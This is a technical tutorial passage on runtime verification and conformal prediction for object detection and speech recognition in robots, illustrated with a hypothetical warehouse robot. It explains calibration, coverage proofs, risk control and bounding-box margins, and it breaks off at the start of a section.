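# Runtime verification and conformal prediction for object detection and speech recognition in robots

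## Object detectors, speech recognisers and runtime monitors in a robot

Runtime verification checks a system's observed behaviour against a stated property while the system is running. This has become harder in robots because much of what a modern robot does depends on learned models, such as object detectors, which find things in camera images, and speech recognisers, which turn audio into text. Either can be wrong without any outward sign. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of possible answers with a failure rate the user chooses beforehand, is one way to judge how far to rely on such a model while the robot is working. Statistical checks on the incoming images are another.

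An imaginary warehouse robot moves pallets between racks, using a camera, a microphone and an on-board computer. Keeping clear of people and halting when someone shouts "stop" matter more than moving the pallets. Real projects have worked on similar systems. In *A Situationally Aware Voice-Commandable Robotic Forklift Working Alongside People*, Walter, Antone and colleagues describe a multi-ton machine they built at MIT. In *Spoken command of large mobile robots in outdoor environments*, Chuangsuwanich, Cyphers and colleagues describe a speech system for military supply depots that had to cope with warnings shouted from tens of metres away. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* project is prototyping a camera-based person detector for factories that would go beyond the usual light barriers.

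### From a camera frame to a box around a person

The detector takes a frame from the camera and returns a list of possible objects, each with a rectangle in the image (the bounding box), a class label such as "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In an experiment in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026), YOLOv11n, a small member of the YOLO family of detectors, could return up to 300 boxes for a single image. Most such boxes are useless, so the software discards every box that scores below a threshold chosen by an engineer. Published evaluations often fix this threshold at 0.3 or 0.5, according to *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026). The remaining boxes go to the planner, which slows the robot if a person stands in its path. Raising the threshold reduces needless slowdowns but causes the detector to miss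 more people.

To find out how good a detector is, someone has to draw the true boxes by hand and compare. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union:

IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one box covers

Suppose the true box around a worker is 80 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the detector returns a box of the same size, 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 60 × 200 = 12,000 pixels and together cover 16,000 + 16,000 − 12,000 = 20,000 pixels, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.6. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, count a detection as correct if the class matches and the IoU exceeds 0.50, so this box passes. With an error of 40 pixels, the IoU drops to one third. The box then counts as a false alarm and the worker as a miss, even though a robot that braked for that box would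 have been braking for a real worker.

Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on clear daytime street scenes, then tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness without retraining. YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five in clear weather, had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.55 for people in daylight. At night its precision was 0.74, but its recall fell to 0.36. The clear and bad-weather scenes come from different datasets, so darkness may not explain the whole drop, and results from streets may not carry over to a warehouse. Still, this pattern is a problem for a robot that must avoid people, because the detector missed a larger share of them at night even though its boxes were about as reliable as in daylight.

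### Why a score of 0.9 need not mean 90 per cent

A confidence score can be read as a probability only if the detector is calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains calibration by example: predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. A neural network's arithmetic does not guarantee this agreement. Training adjusts the network until its scores separate objects from background on the training images, but those scores can be higher or lower than the actual hit rate. For example, if 1,000 boxes with scores near 0.9 are checked by hand and only 700 match a real person, then 0.9 means 70% for this detector on these images. The hit rate also depends on what counts as correct. If the IoU threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.75, fewer boxes qualify, so the same score corresponds to a lower hit rate.

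Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the mismatch. One sorts the boxes into M bins by score, compares the average score in each bin with the share of correct boxes there, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|, summed over the bins m = 1 to M

|B_m| is the number of boxes in bin m, N is the total number of boxes, acc is the share of boxes in the bin that are correct, and conf is their average score. The formula counts boxes rather than images because one image can yield hundreds of detections, as *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) points out.

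Mahin and colleagues found large differences between designs. Their three YOLO models stayed below 0.03 in every kind of weather. Faster R-CNN, an older design that first proposes regions and then classifies them, rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. DETR, which uses the transformer architecture, rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night.

YOLO is well calibrated at night but still misses nearly two thirds of the people. Calibration doesn't reflect these misses because a missed person has no box, and so no score. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) makes this point and adds that low-confidence detections tend to cluster near zero. Many false detections with suitably low scores can reduce the average calibration gap, which may explain part of YOLO's good result.

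The warehouse robot is in danger where its detector draws no bounding box. According to *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025), detectors provide no explicit uncertainty for these regions and are often overconfident that "no object" means safe. Adjusting the scores afterwards does not fix this. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment on foggy street scenes in which recalibration improved the scores, but fog still degraded the boxes. It also warns that a threshold tuned on ordinary validation data does not guarantee any particular miss rate once conditions change.

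### From a spoken command to a transcript

Now someone shouts "stop before the red line". The recogniser cuts the audio into short stretches and computes, for each, how well the possible letters, word pieces or words fit. Many sentences are compatible with those numbers, and a procedure known as beam search looks for the best. Delimpasis, Moraiti and colleagues (2026), in *NAVIR*, use it to control a robot arm by voice in industrial noise. Their program keeps a fixed number B of partial transcripts, each with a running score. At every step a partial transcript can stay as it is (silence), absorb a repeat of its last word, or gain a new word, after which the program keeps the best B and drops the rest. A ranked list of the finished candidates is the hypothesis list. For the shout in the warehouse it might read:

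1. stock before red line
2. stop before the red line
3. stop before a red lane

A robot normally acts on the top entry and discards the others, including the right answer, which is in second place here.

Word error rate (WER) is the standard score for a transcript. One counts the substituted words S, the deleted words D and the inserted words I in the cheapest set of edits that turns what the speaker said into the transcript, and divides by the number N of words spoken:

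WER = (S + D + I) / N

If a worker says "Stop before the red line" and the recogniser outputs "Stock before red line", the transcript has one substitution ("stock" for "stop") and one deletion ("the") against five spoken words, so its word error rate (WER) is 2/5, or 40%. "Stop before a red lane" has two substitutions and also scores 40%, but only this second transcript would halt the robot. The problem is worse with short commands. If the worker shouts only "stop", the transcripts "please stop" and "don't stop" each contain one insertion and have a WER of 100%.

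*Talk to Me, Jarvis* (Henel, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns an engineer's speech into commands for an autonomous racing car. After a wake phrase, Whisper (OpenAI's open speech recogniser) transcribes the speech. A fine-tuned language model then maps the text, which might be "halt the car", "bring it to a stop" or "stop", to one of a fixed list of commands. The operator confirms the command, and the base station runs safety checks before forwarding it to the car. The language model classified 97.63% of 337 held-out samples correctly, making eight errors. The samples were text, partly machine-generated, so this figure doesn't include transcription errors. Classification alone took 1.39 seconds on average. A warehouse robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel about two metres in that time, and the operator would still have to confirm the command.

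Restricting the vocabulary helps with accuracy but risks producing commands that nobody gave. The decoder of Delimpasis and colleagues considers only sentences that its grammar allows. If nothing fits, it falls back on the nearest valid sentence or, failing that, the shortest one. The system got 98.6% right on their 183 industrial commands, though only two people recorded the corpus and none of its five kinds of command is "stop". Because the decoder always outputs a grammatical command, it could in principle turn a remark to a colleague into a valid order.

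### Which recognisers run on board

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Casting Everything to Online API Services?*, survey speech recognition in robots and find that it runs on board, in the cloud, or as a mixture of both. Many on-board systems use the Robot Operating System (ROS), the common software platform in robotics, which has packages for PocketSphinx (a light recogniser from the 2000s), Vosk and Whisper. Consumer robots rely more on the cloud. Amazon's Astro and the office robot Temi both send speech to Alexa, while the small Misty II can spot keywords offline and uses a cloud service for complex speech. Li and colleagues recommend on-board recognition where response time or privacy matters most. The command "stop" clearly needs a fast response. They also warn that published results are hard to compare because hardware, noise and tasks vary. Some of the noise comes from the robot itself.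 The humanoid NAO, for example, has its microphones next to its cooling fans.

Speech systems run on a wide range of hardware. Henel and colleagues ran their language model on a laptop graphics card. Delimpasis and colleagues used a low-power neuromorphic chip attached to a Raspberry Pi, and added a camera view of the speaker's lips. On a public test set with added noise and unfamiliar speakers, adding the lip view reduced WER from 22.5% to 14.0%. Keyword spotters are among the smallest systems and detect only a few fixed words. *Normalise or condition?* (2026) describes one on a drone's flight computer that needs 3.2 milliseconds of processing for every 100 milliseconds of audio. It responds in about 200 milliseconds, because two successive stretches of audio must give the same result. A warehouse robot should probably use such a spotter for "stop" and a full recogniser for everything else.

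Full recognisers are now accurate and fast, at least on large machines. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 60 systems, stripping punctuation, capitals and fillers such as "uh" before computing WER. In October 2025 Whisper Large v3 averaged 7.44% on English, and NVIDIA's much smaller Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 averaged 6.05% at roughly 23 times the speed. The timings come from a data-centre processor, and the recordings are mostly audiobooks, meetings and speeches rather than commands shouted over machinery.

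### Testing, proof and runtime verification

Before deploying a robot, its builders can test it by running it, or a simulation of it, through chosen situations. Testing exercises the real software but covers only the situations someone thought to try. Model checking is a form of proof in which a program explores every possible behaviour of a mathematical model of the system. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes how Dust and colleagues used the UPPAAL model checker on programs for ROS 2, the current generation of ROS, to verify response delays and rule out overflowing message buffers. Such a proof applies to the real robot only as far as the model resembles it.

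Runtime verification checks individual runs of a system and does not claim to cover all of them. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) describes a runtime monitor that receives events from one execution and checks them against a formal property, either live or afterwards from a log. *Increasing Confidence in Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) combines runtime verification with proof. Model checking needs assumptions about the environment, and the paper uses monitors to detect when an assumption no longer holds. It also uses them to check during operation that a robot respects limits on its distance and speed near people, which developers can only estimate in advance.

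The classic example of runtime monitoring in robots is *ROSRV* (Huang, Erdogan and colleagues, 2014). A ROS robot runs many separate programs, called nodes, that exchange messages over named channels. ROSRV places monitors between the nodes to check these messages, without changing the nodes themselves. Huang and colleagues tested it on LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle with a paintball gun. By default, nothing prevents the vehicle from shooting itself. The monitor checks each joint-position message and turns a flag on if the gun's tilt is above −0.45, and off otherwise. It drops any trigger message that arrives while the flag is off. With more than ten nodes, the checks delayed messages by a few milliseconds. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had proved the monitors themselves correct.

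Dropping a message is not always enough to stop an unsafe action. In newer work by Paltrinieri and Ferrando, a monitor lets a mobile robot drive only when its arm is in a safe pose. Once the navigation software has accepted a destination, the robot would keep moving even if the monitor blocked the software's progress reports, so the monitor has to send a cancellation.

### Monitoring a model without the right answer

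The LandShark rule works because the tilt of the gun is a measured quantity. A similar rule for the warehouse would require the robot to stay below 0.3 metres per second whenever a person is within two metres. A ROSRV-style monitor can enforce this rule on the detector's output. But if the detector misses a worker, the monitor receives no message about a person and passes every speed command, so the robot can drive into the worker even though the rule holds on all the messages. Similarly, a rule that the robot must brake on the word "stop" doesn't help if the speech recogniser transcribes the word as "stock".

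To catch such an error directly, the monitor would need the true boxes or the true words, which it doesn't have during operation. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) treats this lack of labels as the defining difficulty and surveys ways around it. Some researchers train a second network on past failures of the first. Others look for contradictions, such as an object that appears in only one of two stereo images, or use the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. All of these signals are indirect, and uncertainty estimates can also fail because networks often make wrong predictions with high confidence on data unlike their training data.

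Two indirect methods can support explicit statistical claims. Conformal prediction works on the model's output. It uses labelled examples to enlarge the detector's box, or to keep several transcripts instead of one, until the resulting prediction set contains the truth at a chosen rate. The other method works on the input, comparing statistics of the incoming images with those of images on which someone has already measured the detector's accuracy. Both rely on labelled data collected earlier, so both need some assumption about how today's warehouse resembles the place where the data came from.

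## What conformal prediction guarantees

Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s onwards. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, leaves the trained model unchanged and needs only a calibration set of labelled examples not used in training. Full conformal prediction needs no separate calibration set, but it has to refit the model for every candidate answer to every new input (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, 2024). This is hardly feasible for a large neural network on a working robot.

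### From calibration scores to a prediction set

Say the warehouse robot understands twelve commands and its speech system gives each of them a probability. A worker shouts, and the system returns 0.52 for "stop", 0.31 for "drop" and less than 0.10 for every other command. As with a detector's confidence scores, nothing ensures that 0.52 means 52%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2023), in *Conformal Prediction*, give a recipe for turning such numbers into a set with a known failure rate:

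1. Collect n labelled examples that the model has not seen in training.
2. For each example, compute a nonconformity score, a number that is high when the true answer fits the model's output badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer.
3. Choose an error level α and sort the scores. The threshold q is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up.
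4. For a new input, compute the score of every possible answer and return all answers that score q or less.

With 99 recorded commands and α = 0.1, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the robot keeps every command with a probability of at least 0.15. The shout above gives the set {stop, drop}. A clear shout with a probability of 0.96 for "stop" gives {stop}. A mumble that spreads the probability over all twelve commands, with none reaching 0.15, gives an empty set. An empty set is certainly wrong, and a runtime monitor can treat it as an alarm.

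The guarantee holds for any score, but an uninformative score produces sets too large to be useful. If the scores were random noise, each command would enter the set with a probability of about 0.9, so the set would contain about eleven of the robot's twelve commands on average. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore call the choice of score an important engineering decision.

### Why the coverage holds

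Let s₁, …, sₙ be the calibration scores, s_new the score of the true answer to the new input, and k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The value of s_new is unknown during operation, but the proof uses only its rank. For simplicity, we assume that no two scores are equal.

1. The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when s_new ≤ q, because that is how the set was built.
2. Since q is the k-th smallest calibration score, s_new ≤ q exactly when s_new is among the k smallest of all n+1 scores.
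3. **This line uses exchangeability:** s_new is equally likely to take any of the n+1 ranks, so each rank has probability 1/(n+1).
4. The probability that the set contains the true answer is therefore k/(n+1). Because k is at least (n+1)(1−α), this is at least 1−α.

In the example, the probability is exactly 90/100, or 90%. In general, if the scores have a continuous distribution, coverage lies between 1−α and 1−α + 1/(n+1), so the sets are not much larger than they need to be. The argument does not depend on the model's accuracy or on the shape of the data's distribution, and the latter is why statisticians call the method distribution-free.

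The third line requires examples that are new to the model. A network usually fits its training examples better than new ones, so scores computed on training examples would be too low, and s_new would rank near the top more often than if every rank were equally likely.

The proof also fixes a minimum amount of data. If k is larger than n, there is no k-th smallest score, and the threshold has to be infinite. The set then contains every possible answer, which is always correct and tells the robot nothing. As Lindemann and colleagues show, avoiding this requires

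n ≥ (1−α)/α

An error level of 0.1 needs at least 9 calibration examples, 0.01 needs 99, and 0.001 needs 999. With the minimum number of examples, the threshold is the largest score in the calibration set, so a single mislabelled recording can determine how cautious the robot is. Safety engineers often want failure rates far below one in a thousand, and a rate of one in a million would need at least 999,999 labelled examples.

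### Exchangeable examples need not be independent

*A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2008) defines variables z₁, …, z_N as exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint probability distribution as the original list, so the order of the examples carries no information.

Independent draws from one fixed distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable draws can be dependent. Two cards drawn without replacement from a shuffled deck of 52 are an example. If the first is an ace, the probability that the second is also an ace drops from 4/52 to 3/51, so the draws are dependent. But drawing an ace and then a non-ace has probability (4/52) × (48/51), which equals the probability of drawing them in the opposite order, (48/52) × (4/51). The same holds for any other pair of cards, so the draws are exchangeable.

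Dependence can also arise from a shared unknown. In one of Shafer and Vovk's examples, a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and nobody knows which. Before any toss, the probability of heads is 0.5. After one head, the probability of another rises to 0.41/0.5 = 0.82, but the order of the results still carries no information. Similarly, if the warehouse robot has a microphone of unknown quality, each recording gives some information about all the others. This dependence does not break the guarantee as long as the calibration recordings and the live commands come through the same microphone.

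The guarantee can fail when the new example differs systematically from the calibration examples. For instance, calibrating a robot by day and using it at night breaks the exchangeability condition. Statisticians have devised weighted and adaptive methods for such cases. Experiments can easily hide the problem if researchers split one pool of labelled images at random into calibration and test sets, because the two sets are then exchangeable whatever the pool contains. Correct coverage on such a split is a good check for bugs in the program, which is how Angelopoulos and Bates recommend using it, but it isn't evidence that coverage will be correct in a different warehouse.

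### Coverage for one calibration set, one class and one input

The 90% in the example is marginal coverage, an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected and all the inputs the robot might meet. The engineers have only one calibration set, and once they have computed q from it, the coverage of the deployed system is fixed and may be above or below 90%.

Lindemann and colleagues give the distribution of the true coverage across calibration sets, assuming independent examples and continuous scores. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, the distribution is Beta(90, 10), which has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. About 6% of such calibration sets would give the robot a true coverage below 85%, and the robot's behaviour would not reveal this. With 999 examples, the standard deviation falls to just under 0.01.

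An unlucky calibration set matters more for a robot than in the setting that Shafer and Vovk consider. In their setting, the predictor receives the right answer after each prediction and adds it to its data, and the long-run error rate is at most α. A robot with a fixed threshold does not update this way, so an unlucky calibration set affects every command until engineers recalibrate.

Engineers can reduce the risk from a bad calibration set by raising the threshold, and can use the Beta distribution to calculate how far. If they use the 95th smallest of the 99 scores instead of the 90th, the chance that the true coverage is below 90% is only about 2.5%. Lindemann and colleagues give a simpler formula that raises the quantile from 1−α to 1−α + √(ln(1/β)/(2n)), where β is the accepted chance of a bad calibration set. With 999 examples, α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, this means using the 939th smallest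 score instead of the 900th. With only 99 examples, the formula gives a level above 1, so the prediction sets would contain everything.

Average coverage across commands can also hide poor coverage of one command. If 50 of 1,000 commands are "stop", 90% coverage permits 100 failures, which could include all 50 "stop" commands. Class-conditional calibration prevents this by giving each class its own threshold. Engineers compute the threshold for "stop" only from recordings of people saying "stop", and the prediction set for a new recording includes "stop" if the score for "stop" is no higher than that threshold. The coverage proof then applies within the class, because a new shout of "stop" is exchangeable with the recorded ones.

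Calibrating each class separately requires more data, because each class needs at least (1−α)/α calibration examples of its own. An error level of 0.001 for "stop" requires at least 999 recordings of that word. Different classes can have different error levels, so a team might accept 0.01 for "stop" and 0.1 for everything else. Lowering the error level for "stop" adds the word to more sets where it doesn't belong, so the robot halts unnecessarily more often. The guarantee covers how often the set contains "stop" when a worker says it, but doesn't limit how often a set containing only "stop" is wrong.

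An engineer would most like a guarantee for the image or shout that the robot is processing now, but Lindemann and colleagues report that this is impossible without further assumptions, such as a finite number of possible inputs. The robot will probably never receive exactly the same image twice, so the calibration examples don't show how the model performs on the current one. If 90% of images are clear and have 95% coverage, coverage on the foggy 10% can be as low as 45% and the average is still 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90. A better score can narrow this gap by making the prediction sets larger in fog, but the guarantee still applies only to the average.

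### Acting only on single answers

A robot given the set {stop, drop} can't both stop and drop its load. If it acts only when the set contains one command and otherwise asks the speaker to repeat, the 90% guarantee no longer applies to the commands it acts on.

Suppose a robot hears 1,000 commands at 90% coverage, and 600 of them produce a set with one answer. The guarantee allows 100 wrong sets in total. If all 100 are among the 600, the robot acts wrongly in 16.7% of the cases where it has a single answer. Every error would fall among the 600 if, for example, the other 400 sets each contained all twelve commands, because those sets cannot be wrong.

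Shafer and Vovk explain that the 95% or 90% is a probability before anyone sees the data, and that seeing a particular prediction set can change it. A set containing every possible answer is certainly right, and an empty set is certainly wrong. The theorem doesn't fix the error rates of the sets in between, so the guarantee, which is an average over all sets, doesn't apply to a group selected by size.

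Conformal prediction still gives a crude bound on the error rate among the commands on which the robot acts. The probability that the robot acts and is wrong is at most α, so this error rate is at most α divided by the share of commands on which it acts. With α = 0.1 and a share of 0.6, the bound is again 16.7%. Lowering α to 0.06 would reduce it to 10% if the share stayed at 0.6. But a lower α makes the prediction sets larger, so fewer of them contain a single answer, the robot acts on a smaller share of commands, and the bound rises above 10%.

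A better design for "stop" is to halt whenever the prediction set contains the word, even if it also contains other commands. Because this rule doesn't discard any prediction sets, class-conditional calibration at α = 0.01 would make the robot halt for at least 99% of shouts of "stop", on average over calibration sets and as long as exchangeability holds.

### Conformal risk control

Coverage treats every failure alike, since the prediction set either contains the truth or doesn't. But in a camera image with five kinds of object, missing one kind is better than missing all five. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to graded losses, such as the fraction of kinds missed.

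The system needs a setting λ that makes its output more cautious as λ grows. In image labelling, for instance, it can return every class with a score of at least 1−λ, so a larger λ returns more classes. The loss L(λ) on an image could be the share of the true classes that the output misses. Let R̂(λ) be the average loss over the n calibration examples and B the largest loss that can occur. Conformal risk control chooses

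λ̂ = the smallest λ for which (n/(n+1)) × R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α

and falls back on the most cautious setting if no λ qualifies. (Strictly, λ̂ is the infimum of the qualifying values.) The theorem then states that the expected loss on a new example is at most α. It requires exchangeable examples and a loss that never rises as λ grows, never exceeds B and is no greater than α at the most cautious setting. There is also a technical condition, continuity from the right. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a simple way to meet the monotonicity condition: *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* uses sets that only grow with λ and a loss that cannot rise when a set grows.

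With n = 99, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the formula limits the sum of the 99 losses to 9. If the loss is 1 for a set that misses the truth and 0 otherwise, at most nine of the calibration sets may miss, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Split conformal prediction uses the same threshold, so it is a special case of conformal risk control.

The term B/(n+1) accounts for the new example, whose loss is unknown, by assigning it the maximum possible loss, B. If the average loss over all n+1 examples is at most α under this assumption, it is also at most α with the true loss. By exchangeability, the new example's loss is equally likely to be any of the n+1 losses, so its expected value is their average. Monotonicity is needed because the worst-case assumption may make λ̂ larger than necessary, and a larger λ̂ must not increase the loss.

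Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. They used 4,000 images for calibration and 1,000 for evaluation, set α to 0.1 and repeated the random split 1,000 times. On average the output missed 9.96% of the true classes, just under the 10% limit, with a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points between splits. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) presents a construction that improves any valid rule of this kind and still requires only exchangeability.

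An expected loss of 0.1 can mean that the system misses a tenth of the objects in every image, or that it finds every object in nine images out of ten and none in the tenth. These two cases are not equally dangerous when a robot is near people, but the theorem's guarantee holds in both.

### When more caution raises the error rate

The monotonicity condition excludes an important loss for the warehouse robot, the share of errors among the commands it acts on. Suppose the robot acts on four commands with confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and only the one at 0.7 is wrong. Its error rate is one in four. If the engineers raise the minimum confidence to 0.65, the robot drops a correct command and the error rate rises to one in three. If they raise it to 0.75, the robot also drops the wrong command and the error rate falls to zero.

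For losses that can rise in this way, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the formula can give an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum, B. They fix this by replacing the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. The new loss never rises as the setting becomes more cautious, so the theorem applies to it. The new loss is also never smaller than the original, so the same bound holds for the original loss. The method becomes needlessly cautious if the original loss goes up and down a lot.

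Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation*, applied this remedy to models that may decline to answer. The models predict whether a speaker's emotional state is about to change, and commit to a prediction only if their confidence is high enough. The loss for a dialogue is the share of committed predictions that are wrong, or zero if the model commits to none. Because the turns of a conversation depend on each other, the researchers treated whole dialogues as the exchangeable examples. They tested all twelve combinations of two dialogue collections, two models and three limits, with 20 random splits for each.

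The average loss stayed within the limit in all twelve. The results for a limit of 0.1 show what this average conceals:

| Dialogues and model | Average loss, all dialogues | Average loss, dialogues with a committed prediction | Share of predictions committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog, GRU-MH | 0.086 | 0.154 | 16.9% |
| DailyDialog, PsyDyn | 0.074 | 0.140 | 16.0% |
| MELD, GRU-MH | 0.077 | 0.570 | 2.1% |
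| MELD, PsyDyn | 0.060 | 0.150 | 4.9% |

The worst case was the recurrent network GRU-MH on the MELD dialogues. When it made a prediction, its loss was 0.57, more than seven times the controlled average. Looser limits of 0.2 and 0.3 gave 0.51 and 0.52. The theorem still held because making no prediction counts as zero loss, and the model made none most of the time. These figures are uncertain because MELD supplied only 68 usable dialogues, and the other model did much better on the same data. Still, a robot calibrated this way could meet a 10% limit by asking people to repeat almost every command and getting half of the rest wrong.

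Wen and colleagues also calibrated a threshold for alarms, meaning predictions that a change is coming. The average loss again stayed within the limits, but the alarms became rare. On MELD, GRU-MH caught 53% of the changes without risk control but only 1.6% with a limit of 0.1. A runtime monitor that missed so many changes would be of little use, even if it rarely raised a false alarm.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) replaces the monotonicity requirement with stability, a limit on how much the risk changes when one example joins or leaves the calibration data. If the change is at most β, an algorithm that meets the stricter limit α−β on the full data also meets α on a new example. For a classifier that may abstain, β depends on how far the confidence threshold moves when one calibration example is left out, and it shrinks as the calibration set grows.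 The threshold should move little if the model's confidence ranks its errors sensibly. Engineers can estimate this movement by resampling their calibration data, though an estimate is weaker than a proven limit.

### Learn Then Test

In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) had already shown how to control losses of any shape. For each possible setting λ of the system, their null hypothesis is that the risk R(λ), the expected loss on new data, exceeds α. The robot may use λ only if a test on the calibration data rejects this hypothesis.

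The procedure begins with a list of candidate settings. For each one, the engineers compute a p-value, which bounds the chance of seeing so low an average loss if the true risk were above α. For losses between 0 and 1, a simple valid choice is

p(λ) = exp(−2n × (α − R̂(λ))²) if R̂(λ) is below α, and 1 otherwise

They then keep the settings with sufficiently small p-values. With a chosen failure probability δ, the result is

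P(R(λ) ≤ α for every setting λ that passes) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability here is over the draw of the calibration set. Conformal risk control limits the loss on average over calibration sets, so a particular set may leave the robot above the limit. Learn Then Test keeps the robot within the limit for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets. However, its p-values require the calibration examples to be independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

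The more settings engineers test, the more likely it is that a bad one passes by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing δ by the number of settings. Fixed-sequence testing is often less conservative. The engineers choose an order before looking at the calibration data, usually starting with the most cautious setting, then test each one at the full level δ and stop at the first failure.

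The method also applies to a robot that acts only on some commands. The risk is then the error rate among the commands it acts on, and the p-value is calculated from those commands alone. Suppose the engineers want this rate to be at most 10%, with δ = 0.1, and test a single confidence threshold. If the robot acts on 600 of 1,000 calibration commands and gets 48 wrong, the observed rate is 8%. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of 48 or fewer errors would be about 0.06, which is below δ, so the threshold passes. With 52 errors, the chance would be about 0.15, and the threshold would fail even though the observed rate is still below 10%. If the engineers tested 20 thresholds with the Bonferroni correction, a threshold at which the robot acted on 600 commands would pass only if it made roughly 40 errors or fewer.

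Angelopoulos and colleagues demonstrated this kind of control on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 5,000 images for calibration. They also controlled two risks at once in a system that resembles a runtime monitor, which rejects images that look unlike its training data and returns a prediction set for the rest. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, they limited false rejections to 5% and wrong sets among the accepted images to 1%, with δ = 0.1 and 8,000 calibration images. A setting counts as safe only if it passes the test for both risks. The system met these limits and rejected more than 99% of 10,000 images taken from ImageNet. The two limits apply only to ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The 99% was measured on one other dataset, and the theorem guarantees no minimum rejection rate for unfamiliar images.

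## Guarantees for object detection: position, class and missed objects

The speech system in the earlier example had to pick one command from a list of twelve. An object detector outputs a varying number of boxes, each with a class and four numerical coordinates. One camera frame may show nobody and the next one seven people, and the number of boxes may differ from the number of people. The output also doesn't show which box belongs to which person. Before engineers can compute a nonconformity score, they have to pair boxes with people and decide what to do about a person who has no box.

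### Enlarging a box until it holds the person

In 2022 de Grancey and colleagues proposed a method for locating pedestrians that leaves the detector unchanged and adds a margin to each side of its boxes. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, apply it to airport runways. It has four steps:

1. Run the detector on labelled images and match each true box with a detected one. Zouzou and colleagues use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one pairing.
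2. For each pair, compute on each side how far the true box sticks out beyond the detected one.
3. For each side, sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α/4)⌉-th smallest as the margin.
4. In operation, move the four sides of every detected box outwards by their margins.

With x running to the right, y running downwards and a hat marking the detector's box, the scores are

left: x̂_min − x_min, top: ŷ_min − y_min, right: x_max − x̂_max, bottom: y_max − ŷ_max

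In the earlier example, the worker's true box is 80 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the detected box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The left score is 20, the right score is −20, and the other two are zero. With 1,000 matched boxes and α = 0.1, the position in the sorted list is 1,001 × 0.975 = 975.975, so each margin is the 976th smallest score for its side. If the left margin is 22 pixels, the corrected box extends 2 pixels past the worker's true left edge. A margin can also be negative. If a detector nearly always draws the top edge too high, calibration moves that edge down.

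The allowed error rate of 10% is divided by four because a box fails if any of its sides fails. Each margin is too small for at most 2.5% of boxes, and the probability that at least one side fails is never more than the sum of the four probabilities, here 10%. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, give this proof and point out that it needs no assumption about how the errors on the four sides are related. This is the Bonferroni correction again. If the sides failed independently, coverage would be 0.975⁴, or 90.4%, barely above the 90% target. But a box that is much too small fails on several sides at once. If all four margins failed on exactly the same boxes, coverage would be 97.5% and the boxes would be larger than necessary. Dividing the error rate also raises the minimum number of matched boxes needed for calibration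 from 9 to 39.

Engineers can avoid the split by keeping only the largest of the four scores for each box. The margin on every side is then the 901st smallest of 1,000 scores. This suits a detector whose errors are similar on all sides. If the detector is accurate at the head and poor at the feet, the single margin adds unnecessary pixels above the head.

An additive margin is also the same number of pixels for near and distant people. A margin of 12 pixels on each side turns the 80 × 200 box into one of 104 × 224, which has 46% more area. A worker five times as far away has a box of about 16 × 40 pixels, and the same margin makes it 40 × 64, four times the original area. For a multiplicative margin, each score is divided by the width or height of the detected box before sorting, and in operation the resulting factor is multiplied by the width or height of the new box. With a factor of 0.15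 on every side, both boxes grow by 69% in area.

### One side, one box, one image

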